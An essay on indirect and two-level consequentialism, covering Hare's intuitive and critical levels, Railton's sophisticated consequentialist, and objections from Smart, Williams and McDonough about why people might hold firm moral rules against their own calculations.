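# Two-level and indirect consequentialism as grounds for firm personal rules

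## What a firm rule is, and why it is a problem for consequentialists

Consequentialist moral theories hold that the rightness of what people do depends only on consequences. The best known is utilitarianism, which measures consequences by well-being and counts everyone's well-being equally; Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick gave it its classic form. Such a theory seems to leave little room for moral rules, because a rule against lying would have no authority of its own, and a person should break it whenever doing so does more good. Most consequentialists deny that people should live like that. They hold that results determine which acts are right, but that people usually get better results by following rules than by working out the results of each act. Philosophers call such views indirect or two-level consequentialism. R. M. Hare and Peter Railton published the two best-known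 versions in the early 1980s.

Act-consequentialism is the view that an act is right if no other available act has better results. *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics* (Hooker, 2020) defines rule-consequentialism as the view that an act is wrong if it breaks the code of rules whose widespread acceptance would have the greatest expected value. Firm rules are a puzzle mainly for act-consequentialists, because in their view rules play no part in what makes an act right.

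Expected value is the usual way to compare acts whose outcomes are uncertain. An act's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In Hooker's example, an act has a 40% chance of an outcome worth +5 and a 60% chance of an outcome worth −3. Its expected value is 2 − 1.8, or 0.2, which is positive even though the act will probably turn out badly.

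Consequentialists disagree about whether rightness depends on expected or actual results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* gives the example of a woman who buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home, but the bus crashes in a freak accident and the teenager dies. She acted wrongly if actual results determine rightness, but not if expected results do. The expected-results view poses a sharper problem for someone with a firm rule, because they can see while deciding that the rule conflicts with their own estimate, whereas they would discover a conflict with the actual results only afterwards, if ever.

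### Criterion of rightness and decision procedure

A criterion of rightness is an account of what makes an act right. A decision procedure is the way a person decides what to do, and it need not consist in applying the criterion. In *Act-utilitarianism*, Bales (1971) used this distinction to answer critics who rejected act-utilitarianism because people have trouble applying it. He argued that this trouble counts against a decision procedure but not against the account of rightness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two comparisons. The laws of physics govern the flight of a golf ball, but a golfer does not calculate forces before a shot. The test of an investment is its total return, but an investor may do best by buying an index fund.

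An act-consequentialist chooses a decision procedure by its results, as she chooses anything else. Calculating the consequences every time gives poor results because people lack the information, the work takes time, they bias the calculations in their own favour, and nobody could trust a neighbour who would steal or lie whenever his calculations favoured it. Hooker reports that virtually all consequentialists therefore recommend common-sense rules against assault, theft, lying and promise-breaking, along with some duties to help. He adds that an act-consequentialist chooses a rule by what would follow if she in particular adopted it, so two people in different circumstances may have reason to adopt different rules.

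The decision procedure with the best results may not be the one that most often picks the best act. Hooker imagines two procedures that each lead to 1,000 acts. The first produces 990 acts that are the best available and 10 disasters. The second produces 1,000 acts that each fall slightly short of the best. If each disaster loses 500 units of good and each slight shortfall loses 1, the first procedure loses 5,000 units and the second loses 1,000. An act-consequentialist should therefore adopt the second, even though she will never do what is right by her own criterion if she follows it.

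### Four degrees of firmness

Rules differ in how strong a reason their holders need to break them. Suppose Ana has promised to meet a friend for coffee at six. At half past five, a neighbour asks for help with a job application due that evening. Ana considers the friend's wasted trip, his annoyance and some loss of trust, and still concludes that helping would do clearly more good. Whether she keeps her promise depends on how firmly she holds the rule that one should keep promises.

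She may hold it as a rule of thumb, a device for saving time. J. J. C. Smart, who wrote the first half of Smart and Williams (1973), *Utilitarianism*, thought an act-utilitarian should hold all moral rules this way. She follows them when she has no time to think, or when thinking would cost more than it gained, and once she does deliberate she goes by results. Ana has deliberated, so the rule has no more work to do. She sends the friend a message and helps the neighbour, with nothing to regret. (Hare objected to the phrase "rules of thumb" for moral principles precisely because people break such rules without compunction.)

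Suppose instead that Ana holds it as a prima facie principle, Hare's name for a simple, general moral rule, backed by feeling, that its holder can override. She still helps the neighbour, but reluctantly, and afterwards she makes it up to her friend. The phrase goes back to Ross's *The Right and the Good* (1930). Ross likewise held that someone who rightly breaks a promise to relieve distress feels compunction and recognises a duty to make amends. He also thought that if keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, and breaking it would produce 1,001 for somebody else, one should keep it. Only a much greater difference would justify breaking it.

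Consequentialists can't accept Ross's explanation, because he held that a promise counts in its own right, apart from any good it does. They can share Ana's reluctance, but they have to justify it as a trait worth having for its effects. In *Act utilitarianism*, Eggleston (2014) describes such a person, who values honesty and promise-keeping for their own sakes and feels guilty at the thought of setting them aside, even when she is convinced that doing so would be for the best.

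If Ana's rule is firm, she meets her friend at six even though she still calculates that breaking her promise would have better results. She might break it, however, if much more were at stake. If she came upon a serious accident on the way to the café, for example, she would stop to help. Hooker builds this kind of limit into the decision procedure he recommends, as an overriding rule to prevent disasters. He distinguishes this from a rule to do the most good, so somewhat better results do not normally trigger the disaster rule.

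An exceptionless rule would also require Ana to go past the accident. Ross attributes this sort of position to Kant, for whom the duties to keep promises, pay debts and tell the truth never give way to the duty to relieve distress. An exceptionless rule can be narrow, though. "Never break a promise except to save a life" has an exception in its wording, and a person can hold it without ever departing from that wording. *The Deceptive Nature of Rules*, an article on rules in law and morality, uses the term "serious rule" for one that settles what to do in every case within its terms.

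A prima facie principle and a firm rule differ in degree. Ross's promiser, who won't break her word to produce 1,001 units of good instead of 1,000, already keeps a promise when breaking it would do slightly more good. A person who sticks to a principle even when breaking it would do much more good has a firm rule in practice, even if she calls it a prima facie principle.

### The charge of rule worship

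Smart thought this kind of firmness was irrational. He was criticizing rule-utilitarians, who presumably recommend rules because they care about human happiness. He asked why they should follow a rule when they know that breaking it would do more good, and he called doing so "rule worship". The charge applies at least as well to an act-consequentialist who follows a firm rule in such a case, since she is acting wrongly by her own criterion.

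Smart dismissed two familiar reasons for keeping a rule when breaking it would do more good. The first is that keeping the rule does the most good in most cases, but the question is about this particular case. The second is that it would be better for everyone to keep the rule than for nobody to, but it is also possible for some people to keep it and others not to.

Someone who amends a rule every time her calculation favours an exception is no longer bound by it. If helping with an urgent job application justifies missing a coffee, Ana can add that exception and go on keeping her rule to the letter. But she has the same reason to add the next good exception, and the one after it. Smart took this argument from the philosopher David Lyons, who concluded that a rule revised in this way would require the same acts as act-utilitarianism. Smart went further and suspected that only one rule would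 be left, "maximize probable benefit".

A better answer, which Smart partly accepted, is that people should distrust their calculations. He imagined a man choosing between two jobs who has informally promised to take the one with lower pay. The man may well underestimate the harm of breaking his word and exaggerate the good he could do in the better-paid job. If he suspects this bias, trusting the rule that promises should be kept may bring him closer to what an unbiased utilitarian would advise. G. E. Moore had gone further, arguing on utilitarian grounds that one should never reason as a utilitarian in a concrete case. Smart thought Moore exaggerated both the usefulness of rules and the human tendency to unconscious bias.

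Distrusting one's own calculation may well be the right response in a great many real cases. If Ana doubts her calculation, she can include that doubt in it, and the expected value may then favour keeping the promise, which leaves nothing to explain. But distrust does not resolve the hardest case, in which someone has allowed for her own bias as well as she can and still believes that breaking the rule would be better.

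Hooker gives a low-stakes version set in an office. Your boss asks whether you left work early yesterday. You did, but she and your colleagues were elsewhere, so you are very confident that a lie would go undetected, and you are nearly certain that the truth will annoy her and cause tension. Suppose you could calculate the expected values on the spot and found that lying had the higher one. Under the decision procedure that consequentialists recommend, you would still tell the truth, because no disaster threatens. But by the standard of expected-value act-consequentialism, telling the truth is wrong.

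Hooker finds it odd to condemn an act that someone chose by the very procedure the theory recommends to her. Act-consequentialists reply that they judge the procedure, the act and the blame separately, each by its own results. Hooker grants that these judgments are consistent, but he finds the combination so counterintuitive that he prefers rule-consequentialism. The reply seems adequate for an onlooker, who can assess the procedure and the act separately. It gives less help to the person facing her boss, who knows both verdicts but must give one answer. Writing about law in *The Gap*, Alexander (1991) describes the same mismatch as an "always-possible gap" between what people have reason to do and what they have reason to make their rules require.

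### The researcher's testimony

In a hypothetical case, a policy researcher has a rule never to mislead officials. She is about to testify to a legislative committee about an AI safety bill that she has good reason to think is useful. One of the test results she will present is weaker than the rest. She calculates that overstating it would raise the bill's chance of becoming law by five percentage points.

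Suppose the law would be worth 100 units of good, so that five percentage points are worth 5 units. She estimates a one in ten chance of being found out, which would do 20 units of damage to her own standing and to later witnesses, so the expected loss is 2 units. Overstating the result therefore has an expected net gain of 3 units. She has checked the calculation for wishful thinking and believes it. If her rule were a rule of thumb, she would overstate the result. If it were a prima facie principle, she would feel uneasy about overstating the result but might still do it. If it were a firm rule, she would report what the test found.

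The first question is whether she can coherently keep the rule while believing her calculation. She thinks that results alone make acts right and that accurate testimony will have the worse results, yet she means to give accurate testimony. The second question is when, if ever, she should break the rule. She might override it, breaking it in this one case while continuing to hold it, or she might amend it for all future cases. If she cannot coherently keep the rule against her calculation, she should break it whenever she calculates that doing so would have better results. If she can, the second question is still open, because even if she should keep the rule when breaking it would gain five percentage points, she might be right to break it for a gain of fifty.

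Both questions are especially difficult for people who think that AI could cause human extinction. For them, a law that made extinction even slightly less likely might be worth millions of units instead of 100, and five percentage points of that would far outweigh the 2 units on the other side, unless the harm from exposure grew as well. At such stakes, the loss from keeping almost any rule can look too great. Some people in the AI-safety debate speak of "deontological bars", meaning hard rules that good consequences may not outweigh. *What Deontological Bars?*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, considers a blogger who could spread misinformation for a good cause. It concludes that losing 10% of votes or donations to less scrupulous rivals would not justify doing so, then asks what percentage would, if any.

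## Hare's two levels of moral thinking

A person with a firm rule, such as telling the truth or keeping promises, seems to think both that she ought to follow it and that she ought to do whatever has the best results. The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare thought that people can reasonably hold both opinions, because each comes from a different kind of thinking. He outlined this view in *Moral Conflicts* (1978) and developed it at length in his book *Moral Thinking* (1981).

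Hare began with a small conflict of duties. He has promised to take his children for a picnic on the river, but a lifelong friend from Australia turns up in Oxford for one afternoon and wants Hare to show him and his wife round the colleges. If Hare decides that, all things considered, he ought to go with his friend, he still thinks, in some sense, that he ought not to break his promise. On his account, the thought about the promise belongs to the intuitive level, where people apply prima facie principles they have already learned. The all-things-considered verdict belongs to the critical level, where they settle conflicts between those principles and decide which principles to have.

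### The archangel and the prole

Hare imagined two beings who each use only one of the levels. The archangel has superhuman knowledge and powers of thought, and no human weaknesses. When he meets a new situation, he sees all its features at once, including the consequences of everything he could do, and works out the right act in a moment. He doesn't need good habits, moral feelings or principles learned in advance. The prole, whose name comes from Orwell's *1984*, can't think critically at all, even when he has plenty of time. He depends entirely on principles and dispositions, which he has to get from other people by education or imitation.

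Hare said that everyone is partly archangel and partly prole, to degrees that vary between people and occasions. How far someone should trust her own critical thinking therefore depends on how good she is at it, and he didn't think she could learn that from philosophy. If she overrates herself, she may end up as a fallen archangel. But people can't all behave like proles all the time, because somebody has to choose the principles.

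Hare's criterion of rightness is that the right act is the one an archangel would choose. The intuitive level is a decision procedure for people who can't think like archangels, and it approximates the archangel's answers. Hare also distinguished the right act from the rational one, which he described (crudely, as he admitted) as the act most likely to be right. It may therefore be rational for Ana to meet her friend for coffee even if an archangel would have told her to help her neighbour.

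### Why everyday principles have to be simple

Hare gave two reasons why the principles people live by must be fairly simple. The psychological reason is that nobody could learn a principle past a certain level of complexity. People can know more than they can put into words, so a principle can still be somewhat more complicated than any sentence they could recite. The practical reason is that no future situation will match a past one in every detail, so a useful principle has to pick out a few important features that many situations share. Hare asked his audience to imagine driving a car without having learned how, deciding afresh at every moment what to do with the steering wheel and the brake. Munzer (1984), reviewing *Moral Thinking* in *Intuition and Security in Moral Philosophy*, also mentions that people find simple principles difficult to manipulate for their own purposes. A rule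 with more exceptions gives people more chances to persuade themselves that one applies to them.

Simple principles sometimes give the wrong answer, however, because situations also differ in ways that matter. Sometimes two principles require incompatible acts, as they do on the day of the picnic. Hare denied that intuition could settle such conflicts. A person's intuitions come from her upbringing and past decisions, so she would be arguing in a circle if she used those intuitions to judge whether her upbringing and decisions were sound, or whether they fit a new case.

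Critical thinking can use principles as detailed as the case requires. To explain how these can still be principles, Hare distinguished universality from generality. A principle is general if it is unspecific, and universal if it applies to everyone in a given kind of situation and mentions no particular individual. "Keep your promises" is both. "Anyone who has promised to meet a friend for coffee, and whose neighbour needs help with a job application due that evening, should help the neighbour" is universal but highly specific. "Ana may break her promises" isn't universal, because it names Ana. A critical principle could be several pages long and fit only one situation that ever arises, as long as it would apply equally to anyone in a situation exactly like it.

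### How critical thinking leads to the act-utilitarian's judgment

Hare thought that a person who reasons with universal principles of this kind, and understands what "ought" means, will judge as an act-utilitarian would. He relied on two features of moral judgments. They are prescriptive, which means that someone who sincerely accepts that she ought to do something is thereby telling herself to do it. They are also universalizable, so she must make the same judgment about every situation exactly like the one she is judging. Hare included hypothetical situations, such as those in which the people involved have changed places.

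Suppose Ana judges that she ought to help her neighbour. She must then accept the same judgment for situations in which she is the friend waiting in the café or the neighbour with the deadline. Hare argued that, because she has to accept it from every position, she can accept only a judgment that does the best, all in all, for everybody involved. In a 1976 essay, reprinted in Sen and Williams (1982), *Utilitarianism and beyond*, he suggested imagining that one will occupy all of these positions in random order, each time with the desires of the person whose position it is. One's own desires count too, but no more than anyone else's.

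McDonough (1992), in *Moral Rules, Utilitarianism and Schizophrenic Moral Education*, illustrates the method with the example of wanting to park in a driveway where somebody has left a bicycle. I should move the bicycle if I want the space much more than its owner minds my moving it, and leave it if the owner minds more. When an act affects many people, the strengths of their preferences add up, so many weak preferences can outweigh a few strong ones.

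Many philosophers doubt that all this follows from the meaning of a word. Thomas Nagel, reviewing *Moral Thinking* in the London Review of Books, pointed out that a libertarian and a socialist can both universalize their judgments about taxation and still disagree, without either misusing moral language. He thought Hare had relied on an unstated moral intuition that nobody should prefer his own lesser good to the greater good of another. Nagel seems right, but the two-level structure doesn't depend on that derivation, so someone who is a consequentialist for other reasons can adopt it unchanged. Hare thought even a Kantian could use it, by adopting the maxims whose acceptance would bring people's acts closest to those of an archangel who applied the categorical imperative directly.

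### Choosing principles by the results of accepting them

People use critical thinking both to decide particular cases and to choose their prima facie principles. According to Hare, the best set of principles is the one whose acceptance leads people to act most nearly as they would if they could always think critically.

Hare wrote of accepting principles rather than obeying them, and the difference matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* distinguishes a principle's observance utility, the good that comes of people doing what it requires, from its acceptance utility, which is roughly the good that comes of their intending to. A principle that permitted adultery when a marriage was breaking up anyway might have a higher observance utility than a simple ban. But some people who want an affair easily persuade themselves that a marriage is already over. If enough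 of them accepted the qualified principle, they might do more harm than they would under the simple ban. In that case, the ban would have the higher acceptance utility.

The same distinction helps answer Lyons's argument that endlessly amended rules collapse into act-utilitarianism. Hare accepted the argument for critical principles, because these can be as specific as anyone likes. It does not apply to prima facie principles, which people have to learn and use. A rule with every good exception written into it might be the best one to obey, but nobody could learn it, and people would misapply it in their own favour. Each of Ana's amendments to her rule about promises may be correct as worded and still leave her with a worse rule to live by.

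Hare's phrase about acting "most nearly" as a critical thinker would is ambiguous. Of Hooker's two decision procedures, the one with the 10 disasters matches the archangel's choices far more often, but the other does much more good. Hare must have preferred the one that does more good, because he wrote in *Moral Thinking*, in a passage McDonough quotes, that people should choose the principles whose general acceptance will do the best, all told, for everyone's interests.

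Hare's method for testing a principle supports the same conclusion, and he explained it with seat belts. He supposed that belts reduce the risk of injury in 95 per cent of severe collisions and increase it in 5 per cent, for instance when the car catches fire and an unconscious driver would otherwise have been thrown clear. On these figures, anyone who wants to avoid injury should wear a belt, though some people focus on the 5 per cent and reject a rule of always wearing one. A driver can't improve on the rule by making an exception for the 5 per cent, because when she sets off she doesn't know which kind of collision she will have, if any.

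The percentages settle the matter only if the benefits and harms are of similar size. Suppose that a belt prevents one unit of harm in each of 95 collisions and causes some larger harm in each of the other five. The rule prevents 95 units of harm, so it is worth adopting as long as the belt does less than 19 units of harm in each of those five. Hare allowed for this by giving the general instruction to balance the size of the good and bad effects in each kind of case against the probability of meeting it in real life. A bad case therefore doesn't refute a principle merely because someone can imagine it, but even a very rare case can do so if its harm is large enough to outweigh its rarity.

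Hare thought that novelists had damaged popular morality by ignoring probabilities. D. H. Lawrence could describe a marriage in which fidelity leads to misery so vividly that readers took it for an everyday occurrence. Hare made the same criticism of philosophers who object to utilitarianism with the story of a sheriff who does the most good by hanging an innocent man and knows that nobody will ever find out. He replied that people's intuitions are sound because they give acceptable guidance in common cases, so it is no surprise that they conflict with utilitarianism in a very uncommon one. Nagel, who rejected much else in the theory, agreed that it is far better for people to feel an overwhelming revulsion against torture than to consider it case by case.

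Hare was mostly concerned with principles for a whole society to teach its children. But Yahata, in *An Introductory Study of the Problems of Judgment in Ethics (4)*, notes that *Moral Thinking* also recognises principles for particular roles and for individuals. A policy researcher might therefore have good reason to hold a stricter rule against misleading officials than most people need. She would test it the same way, by asking what is likely to happen over her whole career if she accepts it, not only at one hearing.

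### Why people should hold their principles firmly

Even a well-chosen principle does little good if people reconsider it whenever it is inconvenient. Hare argues that people should hold their principles firmly because they lack time and knowledge and are tempted to "cook" their reasoning to suit themselves.

Lack of time is the simplest of these, since people often have to make moral decisions quickly and under stress. In *Moral Thinking*, Hare illustrated lack of knowledge with a familiar objection to utilitarianism, in which killing one friendless man for his heart and kidneys would save two other people. According to McDonough, Hare replied that the killer would need to be highly confident of several things, including that the man really had no connections and that everybody involved would keep quiet. Hare thought that few actual situations, if any, would allow this much confidence.

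In his lecture, Hare illustrated cooking with a person who is considering a lie to get out of trouble. She easily persuades herself that the lie will do her a lot of good and others very little harm. If she were impartial, she would see that the indirect harm was much greater than the total gains. Hare said that people have dispositions firmly built into their characters partly to prevent such cooking.

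Cooking is probably the most important of the three grounds for anyone with a firm rule. A person with a free week has time to think and can look up some of the facts she lacks. Cooking is harder to rule out, because people who have cooked their reasoning usually believe that they haven't. Her confidence in her calculation is therefore poor evidence that it is sound, especially when the calculation favours something she already wanted to do.

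This also explains Hare's objection to the phrase "rules of thumb", which he thought belonged to engineers, gunners and navigators. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a mere rule of thumb "a paper shield against temptation". If Ana treated her rule about promises as a rule of thumb, she would drop it as soon as her reasoning seemed to favour breaking it, which is just when her reasoning is most likely to be biased towards what she wants.

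### Compunction

Hare distinguished compunction from regret and remorse. He would regret the children's missed picnic even if rain had cancelled it. Remorse comes after an act and implies that one ought not to have done it. Compunction comes before or during the act, and Hare thought a well-brought-up person feels it when she breaks a good principle, even if she is sure she is right to.

In Hare's main example, he is returning to West Berlin with a young woman hidden in his luggage. Her father has already escaped from East Germany, and if the police there catch her, they will pressure her to reveal what he and his friends have been doing. The guards ask what is in the trunk. Hare is certain he ought to lie, and even thinks he is being heroic, but he feels guilty as he does it. He says he would be a morally worse man if he felt nothing. Another example comes from the film *The Cruel Sea*.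 The commander of a warship drops depth charges on an enemy submarine, knowing they will kill shipwrecked sailors in the water, because otherwise the submarine will escape and sink more ships. He suffers anguish, and Hare thought we would think worse of him if he didn't.

A consequentialist can value painful guilt about the right act because nobody can train herself to feel guilty about unjustified lies only. If she tried, she would in practice feel nothing about any lie she believed was justified, including those she had talked herself into. The disposition that makes her feel guilty in borderline cases also prevents many worse lies.

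Hare used the same point against Bernard Williams, who had described a man offered the chance to save nineteen innocent people by shooting a twentieth. Hare agreed that everyone has qualms about shooting him and that there are good utilitarian reasons for bringing people up to have them. But he argued that the qualms don't show that shooting would be wrong, and he noted that Williams himself seemed at least to contemplate that it might be right.

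### How far the firmness goes

Hare designed his principles so that people could override them, because a principle simple enough to learn is bound to give the wrong answer in some cases. He rejected the view, which he associated with Elizabeth Anscombe, that there are simple principles nobody may ever break. He said that a person whose unbreakable principles conflict has no way out, like a rat in an insoluble maze. He admitted that a principle that can give way to other moral principles is also likely to give way to other motives, as when people take a "moral holiday" to satisfy their appetites.

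Hare's argument therefore supports a strong reluctance to break good principles, but not exceptionless rules. For some principles the difference may never matter in practice. If nobody could be confident enough to kill a man for his organs, then nobody should ever do it, and people do well to find it unthinkable. But this conclusion depends on how little the killer could know. Someone with an archangel's knowledge and impartiality would have no reason to keep the principle.

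Hare came closest to defending a firm rule in discussing Williams's example of a plane crash. A father has escaped the burning wreck and has time to rescue either his son or a distinguished surgeon who could save many of the injured. McDonough reports two replies. Hare said that the father is unlikely to know enough to be confident that he should save the surgeon. He added that even if the father did know, he has rightly been brought up to give family loyalty dominant importance, so he will probably save his son.

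Here the father knows the facts, and a disposition that critical thinking recommends leads him to do what critical thinking condemns. Hare approved of the upbringing and predicted the rescue, but he didn't say that saving the son would be the right act. His prediction doesn't help the researcher much as she prepares her testimony, because she has time to think and wants to know what to do. Hare could point out that her estimates are guesses, that she wants the bill to pass, and that she should therefore trust her rule over her calculation. This is good advice for most people in her position. But if she has allowed for all this and still believes her calculation, Hare's theory implies that she should overstate the result and feel bad about it.

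### Williams's objection: two ways of seeing a situation

Bernard Williams argued in 1988 that nobody could combine the two levels as Hare required. His central point, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that dispositions such as honesty and loyalty are ways of seeing a situation, not just a "black-box mechanism" for producing what is probably the best outcome. A loyal person sees her friend's trouble as a reason to help him, without considering whether loyalty is generally useful. An archangel would value her loyalty only as a means to satisfying preferences. Williams held that she can't take both views of the situation at once.

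Nagel objected on similar grounds that Hare turns the immediacy of honesty and loyalty into a kind of illusion. The practical worry is that if a person regards her horror of lying as a useful device, it may no longer restrain her when a lie looks useful. In their introduction to *Utilitarianism and beyond*, Sen and Williams complained that utilitarianism lacked a psychology and asked how anyone could live by it.

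Hare anticipated this objection in *Moral Thinking*. He replied that a commander in battle can think at the same time about tactical details, the overall aim of victory, and the principles of war learned in training. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this reply is convincing only for rules of thumb. The commander follows a principle such as concentrating his forces only while it helps him win, and has no reason to feel guilty when he departs from it. Hare, however, needs people to remain attached to a principle even after judging that it gives the wrong answer. The entry suggests that Hare could allow the intuitive level some moral concepts of its own, so that someone who has to lie to save her father could still think the lie bad in a significant way. But the more independent these concepts become, the harder it is to hold them while keeping the conclusions of critical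 thinking clearly in view.

Another possible reply is that the two kinds of thinking happen at different times. People could choose their principles when calm and apply them under pressure, so they would never be vividly aware of both viewpoints at once. Levy (1994), in *The Coherence of Two-Level Utilitarianism*, remarks that this would be "a sort of mystification" even if it worked. It also wouldn't help someone who remembers, when she has to decide, why she adopted her rule.

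Williams probably overstated the psychological difficulty. People often keep a feeling when they know what it is for. Someone who is afraid of heights can understand that the fear protects people from falls and be no less afraid. But this comparison also shows what the commander example leaves unanswered. If the person who fears heights knows that a particular bridge is safe, her fear may keep her off it, but it gives her no good reason to stay off. Likewise, a person may still feel that she must not lie after concluding that a lie would be for the best. Hare explained why she has the feeling and why she should be glad of it, but not why she should act on it in that case.

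### McDonough's objection: conflicts are too common

Hare's theory also assumes that people will seldom need to think critically about what to do. McDonough, a philosopher of education, thought they would need to do so routinely. On Hare's account, people must think critically when their principles conflict or when none fits the case. McDonough argued that any reasonably varied set of principles will conflict often, and that the example of the picnic and the visiting friend is not unusual. Hare had ruled out the other ways of settling such conflicts. He thought that people couldn't learn principles long enough to cover them all, and that weighing one principle against another without a definite method was arbitrary.

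If so, people would constantly do the kind of reasoning that Hare said they do badly, and they would keep reaching utilitarian verdicts that clash with their own convictions. They would have to be archangel and prole at once. McDonough called a moral education with this aim "schizophrenic". He added that many principles take judgment to apply. A rule against breaking promises is fairly clear, but nobody can follow a principle of being kind to friends without judging what kindness requires in each situation. Discussing the principle of suffering fools gladly, Hare wrote in 1988 that people would end up applying act-utilitarian thinking to nearly all their acts to some degree.

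The objection matters for firm rules because a rule can't protect its holder from self-serving reasoning if she still has to calculate every day. But frequent conflicts need not require frequent calculation. In a note, McDonough acknowledges that Hare allowed people to settle some simple conflicts intuitively, when they feel sure that one principle is more important in the situation. McDonough answers that, for Hare, such a choice makes sense only if critical thinking would support it. That is true, but people don't have to do the critical thinking each time. Ana can learn that a serious accident overrides a promise to meet for coffee, just as she learned to keep promises. Critical thinking done once, by her or someone else, can settle a whole class of conflicts in advance, although people can learn only a limited number of such priorities.

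Fotion, who co-edited a volume of essays on Hare, later defended the distinction between the two levels and warned philosophers against paying too much attention to the critical level. He observed that because philosophers like to examine their society's norms, they give the impression that ethical thinking is mainly critical.

McDonough preferred Aristotle's practical wisdom, a trained judgment that weighs friendship, family and the general welfare against each other without a formula. An act-consequentialist could adopt this as a decision procedure if it had better results than following rules. But it would protect her less against cooking her reasoning to suit herself, since judgment without definite rules is easy to distort.

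His objection is most convincing for positive duties, such as being kind, helping friends and looking after one's family, which compete for a person's time and leave much to judgment. The objection is much weaker for prohibitions, because a person can usually obey rules against lying, stealing and violence at the same time by doing none of these things. The researcher's rule against misleading officials is such a prohibition. She may follow it for years without it conflicting with her other rules, and when she is tempted to break it, she will usually have calculated that a lie would do more good.

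## Railton's sophisticated consequentialist

Hare valued people's attachment to their principles mainly as protection against bad reasoning. In *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984), Peter Railton argued that attachments can also be worth having because some of the best things in life are open only to people who care about something other than results. He wrote mostly about love and friendship, but he claimed that his argument covers moral rules too.

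Railton began with a husband called John, who is unusually attentive to his wife, Anne. When a friend praises him, John replies that people should help each other when they are in an especially good position to do so, and that he knows Anne's needs better than anyone else does. Anne might be hurt to hear this, since she might have hoped that John looked after her at least partly for her own sake. Railton described John as alienated, both from Anne and from his own affection for her. John treats Anne well, but the way he thinks about it is a problem, and consequentialism seems to require everyone to think as he does.

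### Subjective and objective consequentialism

Railton distinguishes subjective from objective consequentialism. Subjective consequentialism prescribes a decision procedure in which a person facing any choice should try to work out which available act would most promote the good, and then try to do it. Objective consequentialism gives a criterion of rightness, according to which an act is right if, of those available to the person, it would in fact most promote the good. A sophisticated consequentialist has a standing commitment to leading the life with the best results of those open to her, but no special commitment to any way of making decisions. She calculates where calculating helps and cultivates other habits of thought where it doesn't.

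Railton called an act available to a person if she would succeed in doing it when she tried. He suggested that several things are valuable in themselves, including happiness, knowledge, autonomy, solidarity, respect and beauty, and he thought the right act was the one that added most to their weighted sum in the long run. He stated his criterion in terms of actual results, but said his main arguments would also work with expected value.

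Railton gave several examples of calculation defeating its own purpose. Some emergencies leave no time for it. A timid employee knows that if he deliberates about asking for a raise, he will lose his nerve. A tightrope walker had better not reflect on the value of concentrating. Someone who insisted on calculating everything would also have to calculate how long to spend on each decision, then how long to spend on that calculation, and so on without end. He concluded that a consequentialist who recommended calculation regardless of its consequences would contradict himself.

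Railton pushed this as far as it would go. He imagined an all-knowing demon who punishes humanity horribly to the extent that people don't reason as Kantians. Sophisticated consequentialists would then have reason to become Kantians, and perhaps even to erase consequentialism from human memory. In Railton's view this wouldn't refute objective consequentialism, because whether a theory is true is one matter and whether people should accept it is another. (Some philosophers insist that people must be able to teach a true moral theory openly, a requirement that Railton rejected.)

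### The counterfactual condition

Railton argues that a person can aim at a result and also care about other things for their own sake. His example is a competitive tennis player whose obsession with winning keeps him from playing his best. A professional tells the player that he will win more if he devotes himself to the game and thinks less about his performance. He works at this for a long time and finds that he enjoys being absorbed in the play. He also plays better, and he would have given up the new approach if his play hadn't improved. He now plays largely for the sake of the game, but he hasn't hidden from himself that he wants to win.

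The player's devotion is real, but it depends on what he would do if circumstances were different. Railton called this a counterfactual condition. A sophisticated consequentialist meets it if she acts from all sorts of motives but would try to live differently if she thought her way of life was morally indefensible.

Railton's example of such a person is Juan, who is as good a husband to Linda as John is to Anne. When a friend remarks on this, Juan says that he loves Linda and that it means a lot to him to do things for her. When the friend asks about the needier people he could be helping, Juan replies that the world is better when people can have a relationship like his, and that nobody could have one if everyone were always asking who was in greatest need. He adds that people who try to save the world by themselves tend to burn out, but he acknowledges that he can't always put his family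 first.

Both husbands can defend their marriages on consequentialist grounds. John uses the defence as his reason for looking after Anne, whereas Juan gives it only when asked. Railton admitted that Juan's willingness to answer at all involves a slight distance from Linda, but he doubted that overhearing the answer would sadden her.

Chappell (2023), in *The Alienation Objection*, contrasts Railton's view with the more usual advice that utilitarians should follow rules of thumb, such as respecting rights. Someone who takes the usual advice changes her strategy but still wants only what utilitarians want, whereas Railton's sophisticated consequentialist acquires new aims. Hare falls between the two, because he wanted people to feel strongly about their principles but explained those feelings as aids to getting the archangel's answers. If the policy researcher were like Juan, she would report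 her test results accurately because she cared about being honest with the committee. She would give up her rule against misleading officials only if she came to think that living by it was indefensible.

### Juan's extra trip

So far Railton has shown only that a consequentialist may have motives other than producing the best results. To justify a firm rule, he needs the stronger claim that she may have a character that leads her to act in ways she knows won't produce the best results.

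Railton began with emergencies. A person disposed to help at once will sometimes do harm that she would have avoided if she had stopped to think. She should still develop this disposition if a quick response is usually best, because she can't acquire a disposition to be quick only when quickness helps. She can refine it somewhat by learning to notice signs that she should wait, but refinements have drawbacks too. Railton then extended the argument to character as a whole. People can attain some goods only if they have well-developed characters, they can regulate themselves only so finely, and they make many errors in perceiving and reasoning. The best character available to someone may therefore sometimes lead her to act wrongly.

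Unlike the woman in the emergency case, Juan realises that he is making a mistake. He and Linda live in different cities and normally meet every other week. One week she seems depressed and harried, so he considers making an extra trip. If he stayed at home, he could send the fare to Oxfam, which would use it to dig a well in a drought-stricken village. Railton supposed that the well would do more good, even after counting Linda's low spirits, Juan's guilt and any harm to the marriage. He also supposed that Juan knows this and could write the cheque if he tried, but goes to see Linda anyway.

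Railton concludes that Juan acts wrongly but may have exactly the character he should have. To be more inclined to write the cheque, Juan would have to be less devoted to Linda. He might then become cynical and self-centred, and do less for other people over his life.

Railton gave no figures, but invented ones can illustrate how this is possible. Suppose Juan faces ten such choices in his life, and each extra trip does 10 units less good than a donation would. Because of his devotion, he then does 100 units less good across those choices. A less devoted Juan would donate all ten times, but suppose his cynicism would lead him to do 400 units less good in the rest of his life. Juan does 300 units more good overall with the devoted character, even though he acts wrongly on ten occasions.

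Juan would do more good if he kept his devotion but stayed at home and donated the money. He could make each such donation if he tried, and Railton assumed that staying at home this once wouldn't change Juan's character, so the trip is wrong. But Juan can't be this devoted and also steadily ready to stay at home whenever a donation would do more good, so he has no better character to aim for.

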